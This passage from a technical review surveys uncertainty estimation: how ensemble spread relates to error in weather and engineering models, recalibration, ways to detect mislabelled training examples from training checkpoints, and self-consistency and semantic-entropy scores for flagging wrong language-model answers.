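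- The covariance between the two is √(2/π) · (B − A²).

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r = √(2/π) · √((B − A²) / (B − (2/π)A²))

A common assumption is that the logarithm of the spread is normally distributed with a standard deviation of β. In that case A²/B = e^(−β²), and

r = √(2/π) · √((1 − e^(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π)e^(−β²)))

As β grows, r approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80. In *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, Grimit and Mass credit this limit to a 1993 paper by Houtekamer. Hopson, Weiss and Webster note in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill* that the limit is lower for the ensemble variance and the squared error, at 1/√3, or about 0.58.

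The table shows the formula's results for a perfect ensemble. The last column compares the average error in the 20% of cases with the widest spread to the average error in the 20% with the narrowest.

| β | Two thirds of spreads lie within this factor of the median | Correlation of spread and absolute error | Average error, widest fifth ÷ narrowest fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
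| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.72 | 17 |

A low correlation between spread and error doesn't prove that the spread is a bad signal. Grimit and Mass put β for real weather ensembles at 0.3 to 0.5, and in that range even a perfect ensemble would typically have a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53. Yet with a correlation of 0.53, errors in the fifth of forecasts with the widest spread are on average four times as large as those in the fifth with the narrowest.

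The correlation is also affected by how much the spread varies, which partly depends on the weather. In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) found that the spread-skill relation in US operational forecasts differed by region, as did the day-to-day variability of the spread. They also concluded that spread is most useful as a predictor when it is unusually large or small. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes a simplified model of 21 winters in which the spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic.

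A small ensemble lowers the attainable correlation further because a spread calculated from few members is imprecise. Tangsali and colleagues put the typical sampling error of a standard deviation at about 35% for five members. With β at 0.5 and normally distributed members, this sampling error reduces the correlation for a perfect ensemble from 0.53 to 0.42.

Hopson and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a measured correlation with the correlation the same ensemble would have if it were perfect. They calculate the perfect correlation by picking one member at random and treating it as the truth. For rainfall forecasts in the Brahmaputra catchment, at four lead times from one to ten days, the measured correlations were 0.33 to 0.41 and the perfect ones 0.49 to 0.68. The measured correlations were thus between half and three quarters of the perfect ones.

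They also tried a simple statistical model in which the error depends only on the amount of rain forecast. In a test that grouped forecasts by spread, this model did slightly better than the ensemble's spread at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones. A wide spread may therefore partly reflect a forecast of heavy rain.

### Tests that do work

A more direct test is to sort the cases by spread, divide them into groups and compare each group's average squared error with its average variance. Averaging removes most of the luck in individual errors. If the spread is right, a plot of average squared error against average variance should have a slope of 1.

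Even this slope needs a correction. In *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, Spaeth and Roberts (2026) generated 200,000 artificial forecasts from a perfect ensemble, and the slope still became flatter as they reduced the number of members from 250 to 11. The group with the widest spread includes some cases whose members landed far apart by chance, and their errors are no larger than usual. The expected slope is

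V / (V + N)

where V is how much the true variance differs between cases (itself measured as a variance) and N is the variance of the sampling noise. With β at 0.5 and normally distributed members, the slope is 0.94 for 50 members but only 0.56 for five. Someone who expected a slope of 1 would wrongly conclude that a perfect five-member ensemble exaggerates the differences between cases. Spaeth and Roberts show how to estimate the expected slope from the members' predictions alone, provided there are at least four members.

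Another test is interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. If errors are normal with the stated spread, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the prediction should contain the true value 95% of the time. Lower coverage means that the ensemble's spread is too narrow, or under-dispersed. Small ensembles fall short on this test too. Even a perfect ensemble of five would reach only 85%, because its members often land close together by chance and their average has sampling error.

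Good overall coverage, like good calibration in a classifier, doesn't show whether the spread can flag errors, because intervals of the same width for every prediction could also reach 95%. Computing coverage separately for cases with narrow and wide spreads is more informative.

A match between average spread and average error has the same weakness. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, prove that an unreliable ensemble can show this match. This can happen if the members vary too much from one date to another, so that on an unusually hot day the true temperature tends to lie among the coolest members. Adjusting the spread to make the averages match can even make the forecasts worse.

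Whether variance or vote share (the fraction of members in the most common of ten categories) is the better measure of spread also depends on what counts as an error. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect ensemble of 50 with β at 0.5. They predicted the size of each error from past errors in cases with a similar spread, and measured the improvement over using all past errors. Variance gave an improvement of 3% and vote share 1%. When they instead predicted whether the forecast would fall in the right category, variance gave 2.5% and vote share 10%. The full distribution of the members' predictions did best on both tasks, at 6% and 16%.

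### Five networks and three types of car

Tangsali and colleagues trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction at every point on a car's surface. They trained the networks on 3,252 fastbacks (cars whose roof slopes down to the rear) and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estate cars.

Within each car, the spread identified the less accurate regions fairly well. The rank correlation between spread and absolute error was 0.55 on fastbacks and 0.56 on estate cars. The limit of 0.8 does not apply to rank correlations, which can approach 1 if the spread varies enough. But the spread was much too narrow. Intervals of 1.96 standard deviations covered 68% of the true values on fastbacks, while even a perfect ensemble of five would be expected to cover 85%. This was partly because the networks did not output an estimate of their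 remaining error, so only their disagreement counted as uncertainty.

The spread also responded too weakly to unfamiliar cars. The pressure error was 35% higher for estate cars than for fastbacks, but the spread was only 11% higher. That increase was still enough to recognize most estate cars, with an AUROC of 0.88. Notchbacks look more like fastbacks, and the AUROC for recognizing them was 0.56, hardly better than chance.

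The spread averaged over each car's surface was only modestly useful for choosing which cars to simulate in full. For drag, which combines the pressure and friction over the whole surface, the spread had no consistent relation to the error. Tangsali and colleagues attribute this partly to a shared bias in the drag predictions.

The size of the drag spread also depends on how it is calculated. Tangsali and colleagues computed the drag separately for each network and then took the standard deviation. The result was 15 to 22 times as large as when they combined the variances at individual points as if the points were independent. Neighbouring points tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors add up instead of cancelling.

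A single network with a Gaussian process as its output layer did better than disagreement on familiar cars. The layer also learned the typical size of the remaining errors, which accounted for most of the method's uncertainty. The method's rank correlation was 0.73, and its intervals covered 90% of the true values on fastbacks.

### Recalibrating the spread

Engineers can correct a spread that is too narrow by multiplying it by a constant. They take labelled cases that the networks did not train on, divide each error e by its spread σ, and compute

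s = √(average of e²/σ²)

If errors are typically three times the spread, s is 3, and every new spread is multiplied by 3. Tangsali and colleagues fitted a separate factor for pressure and for each component of friction, using 100 other fastbacks. The ensemble's factors were between 2.6 and 3.4 and raised coverage on the test fastbacks from 68% to 95%.

Coverage stayed at 95% on notchbacks and estate cars, although the spread in pressure had grown too little. Coverage probably held because the figure averages pressure with three friction components, whose errors rose much less. The advantage that the method with the learned error size had on familiar cars did not extend to estate cars, where it covered only 91% after the same kind of correction.

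Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2018), in *Deep Confidence*, used a more careful form of recalibration to predict how strongly molecules act on 24 proteins. Their ensembles had 100 networks, either trained separately or saved at intervals during a single training run. For each molecule in a validation set, they computed

score = |true value − average prediction| / e^σ

where σ is the spread. For 80% intervals, they took the score that 80% of the validation molecules did not exceed and multiplied it by e^σ for each new molecule. This is conformal prediction, a method that guarantees the chosen coverage on average if the new cases resemble the validation cases. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender report that their intervals were valid, but they split each data set at random, so the test molecules did resemble the others.

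They divided by e^σ instead of σ because the networks can agree closely on a wrong prediction. A tiny change to a molecule can sometimes alter its activity greatly, and all the networks may miss this. Dividing such a large error by a spread near zero would give an enormous score. Dividing by e^σ, which is never below 1, prevents this but also weakens the effect of disagreement on the interval. If the 80% score is 0.7, a molecule with a spread of 0.1 gets an interval of ±0.77 and one with a spread of 0.5 gets ±1.15, which is only about 50% wider although the spread is five times as large.

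Multiplying every spread by the same factor doesn't change the order of the spreads, so it can't improve the AUROC or a rank correlation. It also doesn't help much when all members make the same error. For the car, five networks predicted drag coefficients between 0.29 and 0.31. Tripling their standard deviation gives an interval from about 0.26 to 0.34, which still excludes a true value of 0.35.

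Recalibration can also fail when the inputs change. In another test, Tangsali and colleagues used 20 dropout passes to predict the airflow around wings. They fitted the recalibration factors on wings at angles between about −2° and 12° to the oncoming air. At steeper angles in both directions, the errors were about twice as large as the recalibrated spread implied.

Even without such a change, intervals can have good overall coverage while the spread fails to flag the largest errors. Tangsali and colleagues used 32 dropout passes to predict simulated car crashes and tested seven new designs. After recalibration, the intervals covered 98% of the true displacements at selected points in the driver and passenger areas. But in two designs, where the structure rebounded strongly after the impact, the errors were 77% larger than in the other five, while the recalibrated spread was 17% smaller.

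A more flexible recalibration also adjusts how much the spread varies between cases. If spread has little relation to error, this adjustment makes the spread nearly the same for every case. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* reports such a result for a forecast ensemble, where the variation left after calibration was only a small fraction of the average spread. The intervals may then have the right width on average, but the spread is of little use for identifying which predictions are riskier.

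## What does disagreement between training checkpoints reveal about an example?

Engineers can also apply an ensemble of checkpoints to the network's training examples, to look for wrong labels rather than wrong answers. For instance, someone may have labelled a clear handwritten 1 as a 7, and a network that trains on this label learns an error. The scores below compare the network's predictions with the assigned label. Unlike label-free scores, they need a label, but nobody has to know whether it is correct.

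### Three ways to score a training example

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often a network loses an answer that it had already learnt:

1. Each time an example comes up in training, record whether the network's prediction matches the label.
2. Count a forgetting event if the prediction matched the previous time and no longer does.
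3. Rank the examples by their counts. Examples whose label the network never predicts go to the top, as if it had forgotten them infinitely often.

On CIFAR-10, 31% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five training runs.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use probabilities instead. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training set), they record the probability p that the network gives to the assigned label. Over E epochs, they compute

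mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

deviation = √(average of (pₑ − mean)²)

Plotting each example's mean against its deviation gives a map of the data set. Easy examples have a high mean and a low deviation, ambiguous ones have a high deviation, and "hard-to-learn" ones have a low mean and a low deviation.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the third score, the area under the margin. It uses the logits, which are the network's outputs before they are converted into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the assigned label minus the highest of the other logits, so it is negative when the network gives another label a higher logit. The score is the average margin over the epochs.

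The table shows all three scores over five epochs for digits that can be either 1 or 7. With two classes, the margin is ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Example | Probability of the assigned label | Mean | Deviation | Forgetting events | Average margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy: clear 7 labelled 7 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Ambiguous: smudged digit labelled 7 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 1, or 2 if the final tie counts as wrong | 0.1 |
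| Suspected mislabel: clear 1 labelled 7 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0, but never learnt | −2.5 |

The suspected mislabel has the lowest deviation of the three. The checkpoints hardly disagree with each other about it, but they all disagree with its label. Mutual information between the checkpoints would be 0.004 bits, compared with 0.04 for the easy example and 0.14 for the ambiguous one, so ranking the examples by disagreement would put the suspected mislabel last. Counting forgetting events alone would also fail to separate it from the easy example, so Toneva and colleagues need a special rule for examples that the network never learns.

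An experiment by Swayamdipta and colleagues supports this. They used WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which a model chooses between two ways to fill a blank, and reversed the labels of 1% of the training examples, all from the easy region. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the reversed labels from either the mean or the deviation alone. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 100% with the mean and 70% with the deviation. The test was easy because it used equal numbers of reversed and unreversed examples, and all the reversed ones had been easy before.

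They also compared the scores with how often human annotators agreed on a label. Annotators usually agreed on examples with a high mean, and once the mean was known, the deviation added little information about agreement.

### A threshold from a fake class

A score only ranks the examples, so someone still has to choose the threshold below which an example is suspicious. Average margins vary between data sets. Pleiss and colleagues found that when 40% of labels were wrong, most negative scores on CIFAR-10 belonged to wrongly labelled images, but on CIFAR-100 up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had negative scores.

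They therefore create wrong labels on purpose:

1. With N examples in c classes, choose N/(c + 1) examples at random and assign them to an extra class that doesn't exist. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, this is about 4,090.
2. Train the network with the extra class and record every example's average margin.
3. Find the score that 99% of the fake-class examples do not exceed.
4. Flag every other example at or below that score.
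5. Repeat with a different fake class to judge the examples used in the first round.

The network can learn the fake class only by memorizing individual images, as it would with an isolated wrong label. Assigning the images to an existing class would be less reliable because some might receive their true label by accident. Both rounds together take about as much computation as one normal training run because each stops about halfway.

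### Why early checkpoints matter

Suppose a few images of birds are labelled "dog". Each one pushes the network towards "dog", but thousands of correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird" on similar images, so at first it predicts "bird" for the mislabelled images too. After the network has fitted most of the data, it can still reduce its loss by memorizing the exceptions, and then it predicts "dog" for them.

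Longer training can change the scores of the digit with the wrong label. If training continued for five more epochs and the probability of 7 rose to 0.30, 0.70, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99, the mean over all ten epochs would be 0.43 and the deviation 0.40. The example would then look ambiguous, or easy if judged by the final checkpoint alone. Pleiss and colleagues stop training before the first reduction in the learning rate, the size of each training step, because networks memorize much more after that reduction.

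In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared wrong and right labels during training on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. They started from pretrained networks, which learn quickly. After two epochs, most wrong labels had a visibly higher loss than right ones. After 40 epochs, the networks predicted at least 99% of the wrong labels, so looking for predictions that differed from the label found at most 1% of the errors. By then, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.73 to 0.76.

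Li, Fan and colleagues also propose a way to audit a finished network when nobody has kept the early checkpoints. For each example, they compute which weights the network would have to change to fit the label better, ignoring the size of the change. A bird labelled "dog" produces a pattern typical of neither class. They flag an image if relabelling it as the most similar other class makes its pattern more typical. This method reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 on the noisiest labels. But an early checkpoint, when available, is easier to audit than the final network. Auditing the checkpoint after two epochs worked at least as well as an established score that adds up information from five checkpoints.

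### Why rare examples look like wrong labels

If nearly all the handwriting in a training set is American, the network will at first read a European 1 as a 7. Even when the label 1 is correct, the network gives it a low probability for several epochs because it has too few similar examples to learn from. A wrong label would also get a low probability, so the scores can't show whether the label or the network is wrong.

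Toneva and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images with the most forgetting events had unusual features, such as a brown background behind a truck. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two photographs of harmless moles, one labelled correctly but hard to learn and the other mislabelled as melanoma. The entropy of the network's predictions followed nearly the same curve for both. Entropy doesn't depend on the assigned label, so they make it positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't, and sum the signed values over the epochs. The sign tends to change during training for hard but correctly labelled examples, while it mostly stays negative for mislabelled ones. One weakness is that an epoch adds almost nothing to the sum when the network is almost certain that a label is wrong, because the entropy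 is then close to zero.

Deleting every low-scoring example can be harmful because the rare ones are often useful. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a network on only the third of WinoGrande with the lowest means, and it reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third. Pleiss and colleagues tested a competing filter, INCV, that removed 27% of the ordinary CIFAR-100 training images and raised the test error from 33.0% to 38.2%. Checking the label by hand avoids this loss but takes a person's time.

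Training again from a different random start doesn't separate rare examples from wrong labels either, because the scores are fairly stable and a rare image will usually look suspicious in every run. Forgetting counts from different starts had an average correlation of 0.89, and the average margin ranked images almost identically in networks of different designs (a rank correlation of 0.98).

### Detection on artificial errors

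In most tests, researchers change some labels themselves so that they know which ones are wrong. Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The most forgotten images were those with changed labels, and the network forgot, or never learnt, every one of them. Pleiss and colleagues report precision and recall of at least 90% for the average margin when a large share of labels is wrong. The method did less well on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet when few labels were wrong.

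Random errors are the easiest to detect because they have no pattern for the network to learn. Suppose instead that 40% of birds are labelled "dog" and no birds have any other wrong label. A network that can't tell which birds are mislabelled will predict "bird" with a probability of about 55%, "dog" with 36% and the fake class with 9% for every bird. The margin is then ln(0.36/0.55) = −0.4 for a bird labelled "dog" and ln(0.09/0.55) = −1.8 for a bird in the fake class. The mislabelled birds have much higher margins than typical fake-class examples, so the threshold misses many of them.

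Pleiss and colleagues tested this kind of error by moving labels from each class to the next. Precision and recall were high with 20% of labels moved, but recall fell at 30% and 40%. With 40% moved on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images lowered the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while a network trained on just the correctly labelled images had an error of 10.8%. When 40% of labels were instead wrong at random, the same method lowered the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%.

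### Detection on real errors

With real data, researchers often can't count how many flagged examples are mislabeled, because nobody knows all the correct labels. Pleiss and colleagues instead removed the flagged examples, trained a new network and checked whether it made fewer errors on the test set.

| Training data | Share removed | Test error before | Test error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
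| WebVision50 (web images labelled by search term) | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K (web images of clothes) | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

The gains are largest for the web images, which probably contain the most wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, removing random images instead always raised the error. But a lower test error doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong, since removing confusing images with correct labels could also help. In one experiment on CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels artificially corrupted, removing the flagged images gave a slightly lower test error than removing exactly the mislabeled images (34.5% vs. 35.5%).

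To check the labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied their simple classifier to the original training sets of WinoGrande and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels.

| | WinoGrande | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | about 40,000 | about 500,000 |
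| Flagged | 31 | about 15,000 |
| Flagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous | 67% | 76% |
| Unflagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous | 13% | 4% |

These figures show good precision but imply low recall. In SNLI, the classifier flagged about 11,000 problematic examples and missed about 19,000 (4% of the unflagged examples), so it found little more than a third. In WinoGrande, it found about 20 out of more than 5,000. The samples were small (about 50 unflagged examples per data set), and many of the missed examples may be ambiguous rather than mislabelled, but the flagged examples were clearly only a small part of the problem in WinoGrande.

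Li, Fan and colleagues could measure precision and recall on human labeling errors because CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N have known correct labels. After 40 epochs, their audit found 31% to 72% of the wrong labels in the noisiest versions, and 94% to 98% of its flags were correct. Recall was lower on CIFAR-100N, where annotators choose among 100 classes.

### Confident learning

Another way to avoid memorized labels is to judge each example with a network that never trained on it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, do this as follows:

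1. Divide the data into four parts and train four networks, each on three of the parts.
2. Let each network predict the part that it didn't train on.
3. For each class, average the probability that examples with that label receive for it. This average is the class's threshold.
4. Find the classes whose threshold an example's probabilities reach. If the most probable of these is not the assigned label, flag the example.

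Suppose a network gives digits labelled 7 an average probability of 0.9 for 7, and digits labelled 1 an average of 0.7 for 1. Confident learning uses these averages as thresholds, so it flags a digit labelled 7 if the network gives it a probability of 0.75 for 1. It doesn't flag one with a probability of 0.65 for 1, even though 1 is then the most probable label. Separate thresholds prevent too many flags for a class that generally receives high probabilities. Confident learning doesn't measure disagreement between networks, because only one network classifies each example.

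On CIFAR-10 with artificial label errors that were more common between some classes than others, variants of the method had 64% to 70% precision and 86% to 96% recall when 20% of labels were wrong. When 40% were wrong, they had 74% to 82% precision and 78% to 94% recall.

The precision would probably be much lower on cleaner data. With 20% wrong labels, a recall of 86% and a precision of 67% mean that the method also flags about 11% of the correct labels. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average error rate of 3.3% for ten widely used test sets. If the method flagged the same shares of wrong and correct labels at that error rate, only about one flag in five would be correct. Networks trained on cleaner labels should produce fewer false alarms, so this estimate is pessimistic.

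Northcutt and colleagues also had people check 500 flagged ImageNet images. They found a problem in 58%, but that figure includes photographs with several objects and classes that overlap. ImageNet has two classes named "maillot", for example, and "missile" and "projectile" were among the classes most often confused. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper, reports that the CIFAR-10 images flagged by confident learning did not match those in which people recognized errors.

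Confident learning and the audit by Li, Fan and colleagues separated wrong from right labels about equally well, but confident learning needed four extra training runs and about 100 times as much computation. Both methods rely on the network's outputs, to different degrees. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* that calibrating a network's probabilities before using the network to judge labels made detection more accurate and more robust.

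### Labels for fine-tuning language models

The same scores work to some extent on text. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) grouped sentences labelled by dialect according to the share of epochs in which the model had predicted the label, and had native speakers check the labels. For Egyptian Arabic, the annotator accepted two of the ten labels that the model had never predicted, all ten that it had always predicted, and six to nine in each of the five groups in between. Each country had one annotator, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

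Language models now write many training labels, and their errors are often systematic. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined a smaller model that learnt to find names in text from labels written by a large language model. The large model had also made an error at the same place in 79% of cases where the smaller model missed a name, and in 81% of cases where it marked the beginning or end of a name wrongly. The smaller model had apparently learnt many of these errors as if they were correct. Its checkpoints would then agree with the wrong labels, and none of the scores above would flag them.

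Faulty annotation guidelines can have the same effect. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* argues that label error rates above 20% probably come from the guidelines rather than careless annotators, and that rates this high undermine detectors built for mostly clean data. In a test set, wrong labels can also make several correct models appear to share an error.

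A separate language model can check labels without a training run. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) place a text and its label among the examples in a prompt, then ask the model to label the same text again. The model could copy the label, so a different answer suggests that the label is unreasonable. They developed the method for subjective tasks such as recognizing emotions, where people often disagree about the right label.

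A label that is a whole text, such as a model answer to a user's request, is harder to check because many wordings can be right. Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, so there are few checkpoints to average.

### Checkpoints as an ensemble for new inputs

A new input has no assigned label for the checkpoints to disagree with. Suppose every checkpoint reads a European 1 as a 7 with a probability of about 0.92. In the training set, the assigned label can expose the problem, but on a new input the same predictions look like a confident correct answer. Only disagreement between the checkpoints could then signal an error, and Fort and colleagues found that ordinary checkpoints disagree far less than networks trained from different random starts.

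Snapshot ensembles provide more varied checkpoints from one training run. The engineer lowers the learning rate until the network settles into a good solution, saves a checkpoint, and then raises the rate so that the network can move to a different solution. Each cycle adds one member to the ensemble.

In a study of drug activity, Cortés-Ciriano and Bender compared snapshots with separately trained networks, keeping only snapshots whose validation error was below a fixed limit. The two kinds of ensemble were about equally accurate. Most pairs of snapshots made more similar predictions than pairs of separate networks did, especially when both snapshots came from the same cycle. On one data set, however, the least similar pair had a correlation of about 0.92 in both kinds of ensemble.

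Prediction intervals from snapshots were valid but slightly wider on average than those from separate networks. Valid intervals alone don't show that the snapshots can flag individual errors. The intervals also missed the true value more often in activity ranges with few molecules. These ranges usually contained the highly active molecules, which matter most in a search for new drugs.

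## Do rephrased prompts and repeated samples expose a language model's errors?

Sampling several answers to one prompt shows how a language model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Varying the prompt shows whether the answer depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question or the order of its options.

### Repeated samples

How much the samples differ depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. If an answer is one token with probability p, sampling at temperature T gives it a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model gives four options probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At temperature 1, five samples are identical only about 1% of the time. At temperature 0.1, the first option's probability rises to 0.95, and five samples are identical about 76% of the time. The most probable answer is the same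 in both cases, so a self-consistency score means little unless the temperature is known.

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) at a temperature of 0.7. They took the most common of the five as the model's answer and used the vote entropy of the five as a disagreement score, which they call answer instability.

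| Five samples | Cases | Most common answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| At least one different | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Flagging every question on which the model's five answers disagreed would catch 61 of the 101 errors and also flag 38 of the 419 right answers. In the 40 missed cases, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

The AUROC was 0.656 on multiple-choice exam questions, 0.680 on school mathematics problems, and 0.963 on prompts with a formal constraint, such as listing three colours in a given data format. For the constraint prompts, the researchers ran a program that checked whether each output met the constraint, and counted "met" or "not met" as the answer. Anyone who can run that program already knows which outputs are wrong, so they don't need a disagreement score.

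Arana and colleagues also tried to correct the answers in the 99 split cases by asking the models to reason step by step. Accuracy over all 520 cases rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, which means that all 99 answers were then right. Using the step-by-step prompt on all 520 cases raised accuracy to 100%. The models had missed 59 of 200 multiple-choice questions before, so a perfect score after one change of prompt needs independent confirmation.

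### Semantic entropy

To keep different wordings of one answer from counting as disagreement, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning first:

1. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. Also sample one at 0.1, which counts as the model's answer.
2. Ask a language model whether one answer follows from another, given the question, and whether the reverse also holds. If both hold, put the two answers in the same group.
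3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can replace them. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47 bits.

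Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question-answering data sets with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. These models are several generations old, and the researchers withheld the passages that accompany some questions so that the models would make enough errors to study.

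The grouping step can cause false alarms. When one model answered a question about the launch of a television service, two samples gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only the year. The method treated these as different answers, although they don't conflict.

A longer text needs an extra step because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. Averaging this entropy over a claim's questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

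Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, Farquhar and colleagues' term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The term excludes errors that a model repeats because it learned them from faulty training data. For such an error, all the samples fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero.

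### An audit of self-consistency on hard questions

On difficult questions, repeated errors can be very common. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used two hard tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course each wrote their own prompts and used them to compare two set-ups from the GPT-4.1 family: the small "nano" model and the medium-sized "mini", mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini and the full GPT-4.1. They drew 50 samples per question and set-up at a temperature of 1, which gave 265,000 samples on 394 questions. On average, 2.5 people ran the same question with the same set-up.

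Ding correlated self-consistency with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. These numbers look weaker than they are, because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome generally can't reach 1. If few scores are tied, a correlation ρ corresponds to

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + ρ / √(12M(1 − M))

where M is the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. The lowest correlation, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the highest, for mini on AIME, to about 0.87. Ties would lower both figures somewhat. Self-consistency probably works better on AIME because each question has 999 possible wrong answers instead of three.

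The table gives the GPQA results. The last two columns are derived from the others and show what would happen if a person reviewed every answer with less than 80% agreement.

| Set-up | Most common answer right | At least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Errors sent to review | Right answers sent to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 54% | 24% |
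| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 29% | 17% |

GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate than mini but repeated its answers much more often. It reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Overall, 52% of its answers were wrong, so accepting only the high-agreement answers hardly helped.

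Many of these errors did not depend on the prompt. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for everyone who ran it, even though each person wrote their own prompts. Step-by-step reasoning made mini more accurate on both tests, but there was only borderline evidence that it also made self-consistency a better signal.

Agreement still helped save computation. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus, which took 20 samples on average instead of 50 and left the error rate unchanged. Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model was less successful, with an accuracy of at most 36%, compared with 40% when using mini for every question.

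The audit has several weaknesses. The participants took the same course and may have shared code or ideas, so their runs are not fully independent. The participants also did not record the exact model versions or dates. Ding suspects that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would make some right answers look like confident errors. The GPT-4.1 models date from 2025 and are not reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

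Ding repeated part of the comparison in May 2026 with recorded model versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than mini's (89% agreement against 82% on average), and both models were right on 48% of the questions. The difference between the models in how well agreement predicted correctness was too small to be statistically significant with only 48 questions.

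A further check on the same 48 questions used three newer models from Anthropic, with ten samples each:

| Model | Correlation of self-consistency and correctness | Wrong among answers with at least 80% agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 36% |

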